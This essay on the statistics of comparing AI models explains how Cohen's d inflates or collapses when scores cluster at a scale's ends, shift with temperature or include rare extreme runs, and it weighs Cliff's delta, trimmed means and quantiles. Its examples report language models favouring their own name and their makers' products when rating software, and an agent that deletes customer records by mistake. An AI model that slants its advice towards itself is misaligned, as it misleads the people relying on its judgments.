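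Cohen's d comes out too large when the two models score near opposite ends of the scale, because the limits shrink the SDs much more than the gap between the averages. For example, if two models would average 115 and −15 without the limits of a 0 to 100 scale, each with an SD of 15, the true d is 8.7 but the measured d is about 25.

Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, worked out how much room an average leaves for the SD. On a scale from 0 to k, scores with an average of m are most spread out when every score is either 0 or k, which gives

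largest possible SD = √(m(k − m))

The SD formula for right-or-wrong items, rescaled to a longer scale, gives the largest SD possible at each average. On a seven-point scale from 0 to 6, the SD can be as large as 3 if the average is 3, but at most 1.66 if the average is 5.5, and it must be zero if the average is 6.

The same half-point gap can therefore have very different values of d. For example, d can be as low as 0.17 between averages of 3 and 3.5, but is at least 0.43 between 5.5 and 6. Fünderich and colleagues calculated that a study with 192 participants in total has at least about an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the top of the scale, but may have less than a 25% chance in the middle.

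### A d of −46.6

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to find out whether language models favour themselves. In the main task, a model gets eight good words (such as "love" and "peace") and eight bad ones (such as "war" and "failure") and writes one of two names after each, its own or a rival's. The score of a chat is the share of words that the model assigned in its own favour. A score of 1 means it took all the good words for itself and gave the rival all the bad ones, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 means no preference. The effect size is

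d = (M − 0.5) / SD

where M and SD are the average and SD of the chat scores. This version compares one group with a fixed number, so there is only one SD in the denominator.

On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured themselves, with d between 1.12 and 5.25. GPT-4o's preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues queried it through the API, where no hidden instructions identify the model. They then added one line of instructions giving the model either its true identity or a false one, and ran 240 chats per condition. In some conditions they replaced the good and bad words with 12 words such as "me" and "they", to see which name the model treated as its own.

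The table shows what happened when the instructions gave GPT-4o a rival's identity.

| Identity in the instructions | Words | Mean score | SD | Distance from 0.5 | d | Chats favouring the rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | me / not me | 0.058 | 0.218 | 0.442 | −2.03 | 227 of 240 |
| Claude | me / not me | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.499 | −46.6 | 240 of 240 |
| Gemini | good / bad | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.498 | −37.5 | 240 of 240 |
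| Claude | good / bad | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.496 | −26.8 | 240 of 240 |

The d of −46.6 is 23 times as large in magnitude as the d of −2.03, although the mean is only 13% further from 0.5. Nearly all of the difference comes from the smaller SD. With a mean of 0.001, the SD can't exceed 0.032, so the magnitude of d had to be at least about 16.

The published figures are consistent with GPT-4o putting the "wrong" name after a single word in four of the 240 chats and making no exceptions in the rest. One such slip would have given a d of −93, and eight would have given −33. With no slips, the SD would be zero and d could not be calculated. So the differences between −26.8, −37.5 and −46.6 come from a handful of words.

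Two values of d can also differ greatly when the underlying scores are nearly the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, to OpenAI's, Sam Altman, with a mean of 0.963 when the instructions called it Gemini and 0.949 when they called it ChatGPT. Comparing the two conditions directly gives a d of 0.20, but the d for the preference is 10.5 in the first condition and 5.1 in the second, which wrongly suggests that calling it ChatGPT halved the preference.

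Scores stuck at both ends cause a different problem, because d can suggest neutrality even when most scores are extreme. Without any identity in its instructions, GPT-4o averaged 0.527 against Gemini, with a d of 0.06. But the SD was 0.475, close to the maximum of 0.5, so most chats must have been very one-sided. GPT-4o favoured its own name in 125 chats and Gemini's in 114, with one tie.

### Three reasons for keeping d

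Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that their scores were not always normally distributed and that the spreads often differed. They kept d as their main effect size because readers know it, their samples were large, and their groups were the same size.

Readers' familiarity with d is a good reason to use it when its values are moderate. For example, Gemini's preference for itself over Claude on the public website has a d of 1.12. If the scores were normally distributed, 87% of chats would score above 0.5, and 69 of 80 (86%) did. But once d is above about 3, that share is practically 100%, and larger values add nothing. Readers also know d mainly as a distance between two groups, whereas most of the study's largest values are distances from 0.5.

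The large samples make the p-values trustworthy, but they don't make the scores of single chats more normally distributed, so d would be just as hard to interpret with 24,000 chats. Extreme values of d are also imprecise despite the large samples. For the d of −46.6, the usual formula for one group, √(1/n + d²/(2n)), gives a standard error of 2.1 and a confidence interval from about −51 to −42. That interval is too narrow, because the SD comes entirely from about four slips, and another 240 chats could plausibly have contained one slip or eight.

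Equal group sizes protect the significance test from unequal SDs, but they don't determine which SD to divide by when calculating the effect size. Gemini's preference for itself over GPT averaged 0.556 (SD 0.443) under the false identity and 0.989 (SD 0.068) under the true one. The reported d is 1.37. Glass's delta, which divides by one condition's SD, is 0.98 with the false-identity SD and 6.4 with the true-identity SD.

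Neither SD describes typical scatter around an average. Under the false identity, the chats split into two groups, with 137 favouring Gemini and 101 favouring GPT. Under the true identity, 239 of 240 favoured Gemini, and most scores were at the ceiling. These counts, which Lehr and colleagues report in their supplement, are much easier to interpret than any of the three effect sizes. On their own, they support the main finding that a model's preferences follow whatever identity its instructions give it.

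### Small gaps on a rating scale

In other experiments by Lehr and colleagues, the models advised on a job candidate, a piece of security software and a medical chatbot by giving ratings from 1 to 7. When GPT-4o's instructions called it ChatGPT, it rated software that ran on GPT at 5.71 and the same proposal with Claude instead of GPT at 5.55. The gap is about 0.155 points, but both SDs are about 0.16, so d is 0.98, which is large by Cohen's labels.

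Lehr and colleagues concede that gaps like this, often under a quarter of a point, may look modest, but argue that the effects are still statistically large because models use only part of the scale and vary little. That is convincing if a company asks for one rating of each product and buys the higher-rated one, since it would choose the GPT version about 75% of the time. It is much less convincing if the company averages the model's ratings with those of human reviewers, who might differ from one another by a whole point or more. A shift of 0.155 points would then rarely change which product the company buys.

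Some models also vary their answers more than others. *CogGym* (2026) compared human and machine answers to the same questions. Repeated answers from Claude Opus had only 10% of the variability found among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 72% for GPT-5.2. If these are ratios of SDs, a gap of 0.2 human SDs would give a d of about 0.3 using GPT-5.2's SD and 2 using Claude Opus's.

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes a model that gave the highest possible rating on every trial of one type, so those ratings had an SD of zero. It also explains that the SD across repeated runs of one model isn't interchangeable with the SD across people, because the runs vary around a single fixed judgment, while people interpret the same sentence differently.

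### Effects that depend on temperature

The spread of a model's answers depends partly on the temperature the researcher chooses. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) put the questions from 14 behavioural studies to four models, to see whether the answers could indicate which findings replicate with people. They collected 1,000 answers for each setup, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 (up to 1.0 for GPT-4o). Many Labs 2, a large replication project, had already repeated all 14 studies with human participants and confirmed nine.

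At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, the paper reports 12 effects with absolute values above 4, though its tables list 11. The largest was 21.6. No effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2, either in the replications or in the original studies.

The table covers two of the studies. In one, people judge how generous a gift is, and in the other, they judge whether an executive caused a side effect intentionally. The table gives absolute values.

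| Temperature | Qwen 2 7B, gift | Mistral 7B, side effect | GPT-4o, side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.7 | 6.4 | 15.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 21.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | no usable answers | not tested |

Saynova and colleagues concluded from histograms of the open models' answers that a higher temperature widened the distribution without otherwise shifting it. Yet between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.5, Qwen's d for the gift study fell by a factor of 20. Taken alone, the first value would suggest an overwhelming tendency and the second a fairly ordinary one. Raising the temperature doesn't always solve the problem, because GPT-4o's effect was still 10.4 at a temperature of 1.0.

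At low temperatures, d sometimes couldn't be calculated. Mistral's results at 0.1 have no effect size for nine of the 14 studies, mostly because its answers didn't vary. When a model gives the same answer every time within each condition, the SD is zero and d is undefined, even if it always answers 4 in one condition and 5 in the other. With 1,000 answers per condition, a single stray answer in that example would turn the missing value into a d of about 45. Saynova and colleagues counted missing values as failed replications, so even a perfectly consistent difference could count as a failure.

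### Checking d against the raw gap

When researchers publish both d and the SDs, readers can see how much of a large d comes from a small SD. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports both for an audit of six models in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. Each model played a hiring manager who had just hired "Candidate A" and then rated the candidate on 100 statements from a personality questionnaire. The model knew only the candidate's sex. Choi and colleagues ran this 400 times for each sex with every model in every language. They rescaled the ratings to 1–5 and calculated d as the gap between female and male candidates divided by the average of the two SDs.

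The models rated women as more emotional than men in all 24 combinations of model and language. The table shows the five combinations with the largest d. The raw gap is d multiplied by the published SD.

| Model and language | d | SD | Raw gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Korean | 2.04 | 0.201 | 0.41 |
| GPT, English | 1.76 | 0.244 | 0.43 |
| Claude, Japanese | 1.72 | 0.306 | 0.53 |
| Claude, Chinese | 1.52 | 0.236 | 0.36 |
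| Claude, English | 1.49 | 0.279 | 0.41 |

Claude's ratings in Korean are the audit's most prominent result because they have the largest d, but they rank only fifth by raw gap, behind GPT's ratings in Japanese and three of the rows above. Claude's raw gap between men and women was largest in Japanese, but its Japanese ratings were also more scattered than its Korean ones, so their d was smaller.

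The audit's broader conclusion also holds for the raw gaps. Choi and colleagues compared three models built mainly for English with three built mainly for East Asian languages. The average d was 1.27 for the first group and 0.24 for the second, a ratio of 5.4. The raw gaps were 0.33 and 0.08 points, a ratio of 4.1. Choi and colleagues also wondered whether Gemini's d was fairly low because it used a narrow part of the scale. The published SDs are evidence against this, at least in comparison with its closest rivals, GPT and Claude. All three models' SDs average about 0.26 across the four languages, so Gemini's d is lower than theirs because its gap is smaller.

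The comparison with people is less secure. Choi and colleagues point out that Claude's d of 2.04 in Korean is five times the d of 0.41 between Korean women and men who described themselves. But each d is a difference in means divided by its own SD, and the emotionality score is an average over 16 statements. On single statements in Korean, Claude's SDs were about 0.57 and its d ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. Averaging the 16 statements cancelled most of the random variation, which cut the SD to 0.20 and raised d to 2.04.

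People's scores should lose less of their spread, because an anxious person will answer most anxiety questions in the same direction. The audit gives no SD for the Korean participants. If it were 0.5 points, the human gap would be about 0.2 points, and Claude's gap would be twice as large rather than five times as large.

### One run in twenty

Large SDs distort d too. Suppose two models each play a game 20 times. Model A scores 10 in 19 runs and 400 in one. Model B scores 18 in ten runs and 22 in the other ten.

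| | A's average | A's SD | B's average | B's SD | d (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 29.5 | 87.2 | 20 | 2.1 | +0.15 |
| Without A's best run | 10 | 0 | 20 | 2.1 | −6.8 |

With all the runs included, Cohen's d favors A by less than Cohen's threshold for a "small" effect, but removing one run makes it favor B by a very large margin. Neither value makes it clear that B beats A in 95% of random pairs while A occasionally scores extremely high.

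The 400 raises A's average, but it raises the SD much more. If that run had scored 4,000 instead, d would be only 0.30. However high the score, d can't exceed √(2/n), where n is the number of runs per model. Here that limit is 0.32. One extreme run can therefore change d from −6.8 to a small positive value, but not to a large one. Switching to d* doesn't help, since the groups are the same size.

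The value of d in this example is also very unstable. If each run of A really has a one-in-twenty chance of scoring 400, 36% of repeat evaluations with 20 runs would contain no such run and give a d of −6.9. Another 38% would contain exactly one and give +0.15, and 19% would contain two and give +0.34.

Which model is better depends on what the scores are for. If they are dollars and the user plans thousands of runs, A is better because it earns about 50% more in the long run. Someone who needs one decent result today is better off with B.

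Scores on real agent benchmarks can show a milder version of this. In Andon Labs' test with real businesses, Claude Fable 5.2's average lead of $54 over Gemini 4 Neon gives a d of 0.41. Without the Fable business that lost $503, the lead is $129 and d is 2.1. With all ten businesses included, Fable did better in 18 of the 25 possible pairs of one Fable business and one Gemini business, or 72%, while the formula for normal scores gives 61% for a d of 0.41.

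A few unusual scores can also change a huge d a lot. Lehr and colleagues left out eight chats in which Claude Sonnet 4 either wrote its own name after every word, to avoid giving bad words to a competitor, or wrote that it was answering at random. Including them lowers Claude's average preference for itself over GPT only from 0.970 to 0.927, but cuts d from 5.2 to 2.7. The researchers had decided on the exclusions in advance and published both results.

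### Heavy tails

A distribution can have an inflated SD without any obvious outlier. In a standard example, 90% of scores come from a normal distribution with an SD of 1, and the other 10% come from one with the same mean but an SD of 10. On a graph, the mixture looks much like an ordinary bell curve with slightly thicker tails, but its variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, so its SD is 3.3.

If two models' scores both follow this mixture and one model is better by exactly 1 point, d is 1/3.3 = 0.30, which is closer to small. Without the wide 10%, d would be 1, which counts as large. The better model wins 72% of random pairs, compared with 76% without the wide 10%, but converting the d of 0.30 with the normal formula gives only 58%.

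In this example, a few scores shrink d even though they have little to do with how the models usually compare. Agent tasks could plausibly produce such scores, for instance when a run occasionally crashes or goes far off course.

Simulations don't agree on which measure in the same family as Cohen's d is the best fix. *The accuracy of effect-size estimates under normals and contaminated normals in meta-analysis* found that Hedges's g was among the least biased measures for normally distributed scores, but Glass's delta was the least biased when 10% or 15% of the scores came from a wider distribution.

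Converting d into a percentage doesn't make it describe skewed scores any better either. *Not normal*, a simulation study of skewed psychological data, compared d with two measures calculated from it, a probability of superiority and an overlap, and with an overlap measured directly from the distributions. The first three were almost perfectly correlated because they all depend on the averages, while the direct overlap behaved differently. The confidence intervals for d performed well in every scenario, so an accurate estimate of d can still describe skewed scores badly.

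### When a very large d is informative

Sometimes two sets of scores really are far apart and consistent. In the "me / not me" task with Claude as the rival, GPT-4o averaged 0.989 when the instructions gave its true identity and 0.001 when they called it Claude, which gives a d of 15.6. Changing that one line in the instructions reversed its answers almost completely, which is about as large an effect as the scale allows. GPT-4o favoured its own name in 238 of 240 chats under its true identity and in none under the false one, and the exact value of d adds little to those counts.

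A large d means much less when it comes from a small gap near the top or bottom of a scale. Suppose model A scores 100 out of 100 in all ten of its runs, while model B scores 99 in nine runs and 98 in one. The gap is 1.1 points and d is 4.9. We can conclude from these runs only that B reliably makes about one more mistake than A. A harder test might separate the models by 20 points or not at all, since A's true ability could be anywhere above the level this test can measure.

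A reader needs both averages, both SDs and the limits of the scale to tell these cases apart. An evaluator with the individual scores can also recalculate d after changing one of them. If d moves from −46 to −93, or from −6.8 to +0.15, its value depends mostly on that one score. For models, repeating the comparison at another temperature helps too. A d above 10 may be an arithmetic mistake, as the 10.98 reported by Dwivedi and Soni probably was.

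## Measures that can replace or accompany d

In the earlier example, two models each played a game 20 times. Model A scored 10 in 19 runs and 400 in one, and model B scored 18 in ten runs and 22 in the other ten. Cohen's d is +0.15 with the 400 and −6.8 without it. Other measures also differ on which model is ahead, but each can be used to answer a question that a user might have.

### The raw difference, with its interval and both SDs

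A averages 29.5 and B averages 20, so the raw difference is +9.5 points. The confidence interval that goes with Welch's test is

(M₁ − M₂) ± t × √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

where t is about 2 for large samples. Here t is 2.09 and the square root is 19.5, so the interval runs from −31 to +50. On average, B could be well ahead of A or far behind it.

The two SDs, 87.2 for A and 2.1 for B, belong beside the interval. A's SD is about three times its average. If scores can't be negative, an SD that large means a few scores are far above the rest, so a reader can spot the problem without seeing the individual runs. The reader can also use the SDs to calculate d, d* or either version of Glass's delta. *Benchmarks* recommends reporting raw effects partly because they are easier to compute and more robust than standardized ones. But raw effects are not robust to outliers, since a single run moved this gap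 from −10 to +9.5.

The interval also depends on whether the rare score appears in the sample. If A has a one-in-twenty chance of scoring 400 on each run, about 36% of repeat evaluations would miss that score and give a gap of −10, with an interval from about −11 to −9, even though the true gap is +9.5. The supposed 95% interval would therefore contain the true gap in only about 64% of evaluations. A bootstrap doesn't help, because it only resamples the scores that were observed.

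### Counting pairs

An evaluator with the individual scores can calculate the probability of superiority and Cliff's delta by comparing every score of one group with every score of the other:

probability of superiority = (wins + ½ × ties) / (n₁ × n₂)

Cliff's delta = (wins − losses) / (n₁ × n₂)

*Effect size measures in a two-independent-samples case with nonnormal and nonhomogeneous data* (Li, 2015) gives an example in which one group scores 5, 7, 6 and 5 and the other scores 3, 4, 5 and 3. Of the 16 pairs, the first group scores higher in 14 and ties in two. Counting each tie as half, its probability of superiority is 15/16, or 94%, and Cliff's delta is 14/16, or 0.875.

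Comparing each of model A's 20 runs with each of model B's 20 runs gives 400 pairs. A's one run that scored 400 beats all 20 of B's runs, and A loses the other 380 pairs. The probability of superiority, which is the share of pairs that A wins, is therefore 5%. Cliff's delta, which is the share A wins minus the share it loses, is −0.90.

Cliff's delta is twice the probability of superiority minus 1, so the two measures carry the same information. *Five New Nonparametric Estimators of Common Language Effect Size* (Metsämuuronen, 2025) lists several other names for the probability of superiority, including Vargha and Delaney's A. It also equals the AUC, which machine learning researchers use to evaluate classifiers.

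Pair counting is much more stable than d in this example. If A's best run had scored 4,000, Cliff's delta would still be −0.90. In a repeat evaluation with no lucky run it would be −1.0, and with two lucky runs −0.8, while d would go from −6.9 to +0.34. Li's simulations covered 810 combinations of conditions, including skewed and heavy-tailed scores and unequal SDs. Pair counting was generally accurate throughout, slightly ahead of a robust version of d. (Li's printed formula for calculating the probability from averages leaves out the √2, although the cut-offs listed with it include the √2. Anyone who copies the formula will get 69% instead of 64% for a d of 0.5.)

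Cliff's delta counts pairs and ignores the size of each win, so A's 378-point win over a score of 22 counts as much as an 8-point loss. Someone who plans thousands of runs and wants the highest total would choose the wrong model by relying on the Cliff's delta of −0.90. Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, therefore overstate the case when they argue that such measures have no drawbacks apart from having been harder to calculate.

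It can also rank three models in a circle. Suppose that each model makes three runs:

- X scores 2, 4 and 9.
- Y scores 1, 6 and 8.
- Z scores 3, 5 and 7.

X beats Y in five of the nine pairs, Y beats Z in five of nine, and Z beats X in five of nine. All three average 5, so a leaderboard of averages would show a three-way tie, but no ranking is consistent with all three head-to-head results.

On benchmarks with right-or-wrong items, Cliff's delta equals the raw difference in accuracy, so it adds no information. Suppose two models get shares p₁ and p₂ of the items right. Among all pairs of one score from each model, the first model's score is higher in a share p₁(1 − p₂) and lower in a share p₂(1 − p₁), and the difference between these shares is p₁ − p₂. Accuracies of 72% and 70% therefore give a Cliff's delta of 0.02.

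When both models answer the same items, the evaluator also has to decide whether Cliff's delta should compare all pairs of scores or only scores on the same item. If A beats B by one point on every item but grades vary by tens of points between items, delta is 1 for the matched pairs and almost 0 for all pairs. Meissel and Yao think researchers should normally count all pairs, for the same reason that critics reject the paired d. Caldwell and Vigotsky, however, suggest that researchers who report the paired d also report a matched measure, the probability that a randomly chosen change is positive, and cite evidence that readers understand it better. For normally distributed differences, this probability is Φ(d_z).

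### The cut-offs for Cliff's delta

Papers that report Cliff's delta often call values below 0.147 negligible, up to 0.33 small, up to 0.474 medium and anything higher large. Some software adds these labels automatically. The R Documentation page *Cliff's Delta effect size for ordinal variables*, for the R package effsize, credits the thresholds to a 2006 conference paper by Jeanine Romano and colleagues. Judging by its title, that paper is about whether researchers should use t-tests and Cohen's d on the National Survey of Student Engagement, an American survey of college students, and on similar surveys.

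The cutoffs for Cliff's delta come from Cohen's handbook, which tabulates the percentage of non-overlap between two normal curves for each d. The percentages are 14.7, 33.0 and 47.4 for d = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Meissel and Yao describe the reasoning, treating Cliff's delta as a percentage of non-overlap too and using that as a "bridge" from one measure to the other.

Cliff's delta doesn't measure non-overlap. If one model always scores 50 and another scores 0 half the time and 100 the other half, Cliff's delta is 0, although the two have no score in common. Meissel and Yao compare the scores 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 with 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Cliff's delta has a magnitude of 0.40, which they interpret as an overlap of 60%. The overlap is 70% if we take the smaller of the two sets' shares at each score and add these up.

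For normal scores with equal SDs, the correct conversion follows from the probability of superiority: Cliff's delta = 2Φ(d/√2) − 1.

| Cohen's d | Usual cut-off for Cliff's delta | Cliff's delta by the exact conversion | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.147 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.474 | 0.43 | 71% |

The usual cut-offs for Cliff's delta are stricter than Cohen's cut-offs for d. For normal distributions, they correspond to d values of about 0.26 (small), 0.60 (medium) and 0.90 (large), so a difference of d = 0.55 is medium by Cohen's cut-offs but small by those for Cliff's delta.

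The bridge also overstates the error in d. Meissel and Yao compare teachers' ratings at two schools, where Cliff's delta is 0.12 and d is 0.31. Converting 0.12 through the bridge gives a d of 0.16, and they conclude that the ordinary d overestimates the effect by 0.15. The exact conversion gives about 0.21, so roughly a third of that 0.15 comes from the bridge.

Even corrected cut-offs for Cliff's delta would still be based on Cohen's 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Researchers who switch to Cliff's delta because they distrust d on skewed data have therefore usually kept the weakest part of d, its cut-offs. The National Survey of Student Engagement (NSSE), which is named in the title of Romano's paper, has since moved away from Cohen's values. In its guide to statistics, NSSE counts a d above 0.1 as small, above 0.3 as medium and above 0.5 as large for its main indicators.

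### Trimmed means and robust d

Another approach keeps the form of d but limits the influence of extreme scores on both the averages and the SD. GPT-6.2 Astra's five real businesses lost $18, $30, $64, $81 and $254. Trimming 20% means dropping the lowest 20% and the highest 20% of the scores, here one business at each end. The average loss of the remaining three, the trimmed mean, is $58, compared with $89 for all five.

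Winsorizing replaces the extreme scores with the nearest remaining ones instead of dropping them, which turns the losses into $30, $30, $64, $81 and $81. Their SD, the Winsorized SD, is $26, compared with an ordinary SD of $95. The robust d combines the two:

robust d = 0.642 × (trimmed mean₁ − trimmed mean₂) / pooled Winsorized SD

A normal distribution with an SD of 1 has a Winsorized SD of 0.642, so multiplying by this constant makes the robust d equal to the ordinary d when the scores are normal with equal SDs. *Robust Confidence Intervals for Effect Size in the Two-Group Case* (Keselman, Algina and Fradette, 2005) treats the constant as optional and omits it, so its values are about 1.6 times as large.

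For model A, 20% trimming drops the four lowest and four highest runs, including the 400. The trimmed mean is 10 and the Winsorized SD is zero. Model B has a trimmed mean of 20 and a Winsorized SD of 2.05, the same as its ordinary SD. The pooled Winsorized SD is 1.45, and the robust d is 0.642 × (−10)/1.45 = −4.4. Without the constant 0.642, it is −6.9.

Trimming 10%, with the constant adjusted to match, gives −5.7. Trimming less than 5% removes nothing from 20 runs, so d stays at +0.15. Researchers have recommended trimming from 10% to 25%, so an evaluator should choose the amount before seeing the scores.

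Both the numerator and the denominator need protection from outliers. Zhou, Ren and Brooks tried dividing a trimmed difference by an ordinary SD, saw little change in their simulations and dropped the idea. For models A and B, this method gives −0.16, because the 400 is still in the denominator.

Like the ordinary d, the robust d depends on which SD is the divisor when the two SDs are unequal. Algina, Keselman and Penfield (2006), in *Confidence Intervals For An Effect Size When Variances Are Not Equal*, divide by one group's Winsorized SD, just as Glass's delta divides by one group's ordinary SD. Dividing by B's Winsorized SD gives −3.1, but dividing by A's gives an undefined result because A's is zero.

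The robust version is still attractive because, of the methods tested in their simulations, only bootstrap intervals around it were generally accurate. In one setting with skewed, heavy-tailed scores and 100 per group, the usual formula's 95% intervals for the ordinary effect size contained the true value of 1.6 only 75% of the time, and collecting more scores did not improve this.

Still, the robust d describes only the middle of each distribution. Comparing the real businesses of Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon gives an ordinary d of 0.41 and a robust d of 3.1. If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 3.1 would mean that Fable wins 99% of random pairs, but it won 72%. Most of the pairs it lost involved its business that lost $503, which trimming had removed.

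### Medians and other quantiles

The simplest measure that resists outliers is the difference between the medians. A's median is 10 and B's is 20, so the difference is −10 points, which any player of the game can interpret. But the median is nearly useless for right-or-wrong items, because models with 51% and 95% correct both have a median of 1, making the difference zero.

The median is one of many quantiles, the scores below which a given share of runs fall. Comparing models at several quantiles can reveal differences that no single effect size can. The steady model (mean 72, SD 5) leads the erratic one (mean 60, SD 20) by 31 points at the 10th percentile and by 12 at the median, but trails it by 7 at the 90th. The 10th percentile is relevant to a user who needs to avoid bad runs, and the 90th to a user who keeps the best of several.

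Estimating quantiles far out in the tail takes many more runs. With 20 runs of A, the 95th percentile lies between the 19th score, which is 10, and the 20th, which is 400. Excel's two percentile functions interpolate differently and return 29.5 and 380.5. B's 95th percentile is 22 with either function, so A leads by either 7.5 or 358.5 points.

### When the rare run is the point

Suppose the numbers measure damage instead, such as how many customer records an agent deletes by mistake in each run. A now looks safer on nearly every resistant measure. It did less damage in 95% of pairs, and its median and trimmed mean are both half of B's. But A's run that deleted 400 records may be exactly what the evaluator was testing for. Pair counting treats that run as one more loss, however many records it deleted, and trimming discards it.

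To compare how often models fail badly, an evaluator can choose a threshold in advance, such as 100 deleted records, and report how often each model crosses it. Model A crossed it in one of 20 runs and model B in none of 20. The 95% interval for the true rate is 0.1% to 25% for A and 0% to 17% for B, so 20 runs per model are too few to show which is riskier. To be 95% confident that a model crosses the threshold in fewer than 1% of runs, an evaluator would need about 300 runs without a failure. The rate doesn't measure how severe the failures were, so the worst cases deserve a separate description.

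### Two AI protocols that lead with Cliff's delta

*The Dice Roll Method* (Žatuchin, 2026; corrected September 2026) is a protocol for asking a language model the same question repeatedly and measuring which brands it recommends. Researchers who follow it report Cliff's delta first, with a bootstrap interval, and then a d calculated from 20% trimmed means and Winsorized variances. They give the ordinary d only in a footnote, with a warning that skewed counts with many zeros make it misleading.

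The warning applies to only some of the data that Žatuchin reanalysed. In a set of gift recommendations, two of the three models named almost no brands, and scores clustered near zero are a problem for d. But Gemini named an average of 11.8 brands per answer, with a variance of 11.9. Counts like these are typically close to symmetrical, so an ordinary d would cause few problems there.

The number of runs matters more than the choice between d and Cliff's delta. Several of the studies behind the protocol used five runs per condition. In Žatuchin's simulations, five runs gave a 15–19% chance of detecting a Cliff's delta of 0.474, and an 80% chance took 15 to 25 runs. Size labels are also unreliable with five runs. If two identical models each get five runs and no scores tie, Cliff's delta will be "large" in one direction or the other 22% of the time.

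Readers who apply the protocol should use the corrected version, because some results in the first version came from synthetic data. Žatuchin has withdrawn the fixed recommendations for the number of runs that were based on those results. All five reanalysed studies come from Žatuchin's research group, and Rankfor.AI, a company Žatuchin is affiliated with, uses the protocol in a commercial product.

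*The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, June 2026), an audit of six models, used Cliff's delta and a rank-based significance test because most of its sets of scores failed a test of normality. The models played countries and institutions in a simulated maritime crisis, in ten games in English and ten in Turkish. GPT-4o scored every public statement from 0 to 1 for coercive rhetoric (threats and ultimatums) and for willingness to concede. Mehmetcik averaged the scores within each game, so each set held one model's ten independent scores in one language.

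A normality test is a weak basis for choosing an effect size. With ten scores it misses many departures from normality, and with thousands it detects trivial ones. It also can't reveal whether readers care about how often the language makes a difference or about how large the difference is. The audit's three main results for coercive rhetoric show that these can diverge:

| Model | English average | Turkish average | Raw difference | Cliff's delta |
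|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0.645 | 0.765 | +0.120 | +0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.480 | 0.185 | −0.295 | −0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.870 | 0.755 | −0.115 | −0.86 |

Language changed Gemini's rhetoric about two and a half times as much as it changed the other two models', but ranking by Cliff's delta alone would put Gemini last. Only Llama's change clearly passes the audit's correction for multiple tests, based on the published p-values. But DeepSeek's p-value of 0.006 looks too high for a Cliff's delta of −0.86 and may be an error.

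In one case, Cliff's delta can be converted directly into a count of games. Gemini made no concessions in its ten Turkish games, and its Cliff's delta for concessions was −0.30, so it must have made at least one concession in exactly three of its ten English games.

### Matching the measure to the question

Combining several studies is the one task where d and its variants still have a clear advantage. Metsämuuronen points out that pair-based measures are hard to combine unless the original papers report them or publish their raw data. Evaluators can calculate g*, which Delacre and colleagues recommend, from the averages, SDs and sample sizes that many papers print, though its reliability depends on those averages and SDs. For models A and B, g* is 0.15.

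| Question | Measure | Result for A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Which model usually scores higher? | Probability of superiority or Cliff's delta | A wins 5% of pairs; Cliff's delta is −0.90 |
| Which model gains more on average? | Raw difference with its interval and both SDs | +9.5 points (−31 to +50); SDs of 87.2 and 2.1 |
| How often does something extreme happen? | Share of runs beyond a threshold set in advance | 1 of 20 runs above 100, against 0 of 20 |
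| How does the gap combine with results on other scales? | g* | +0.15 |
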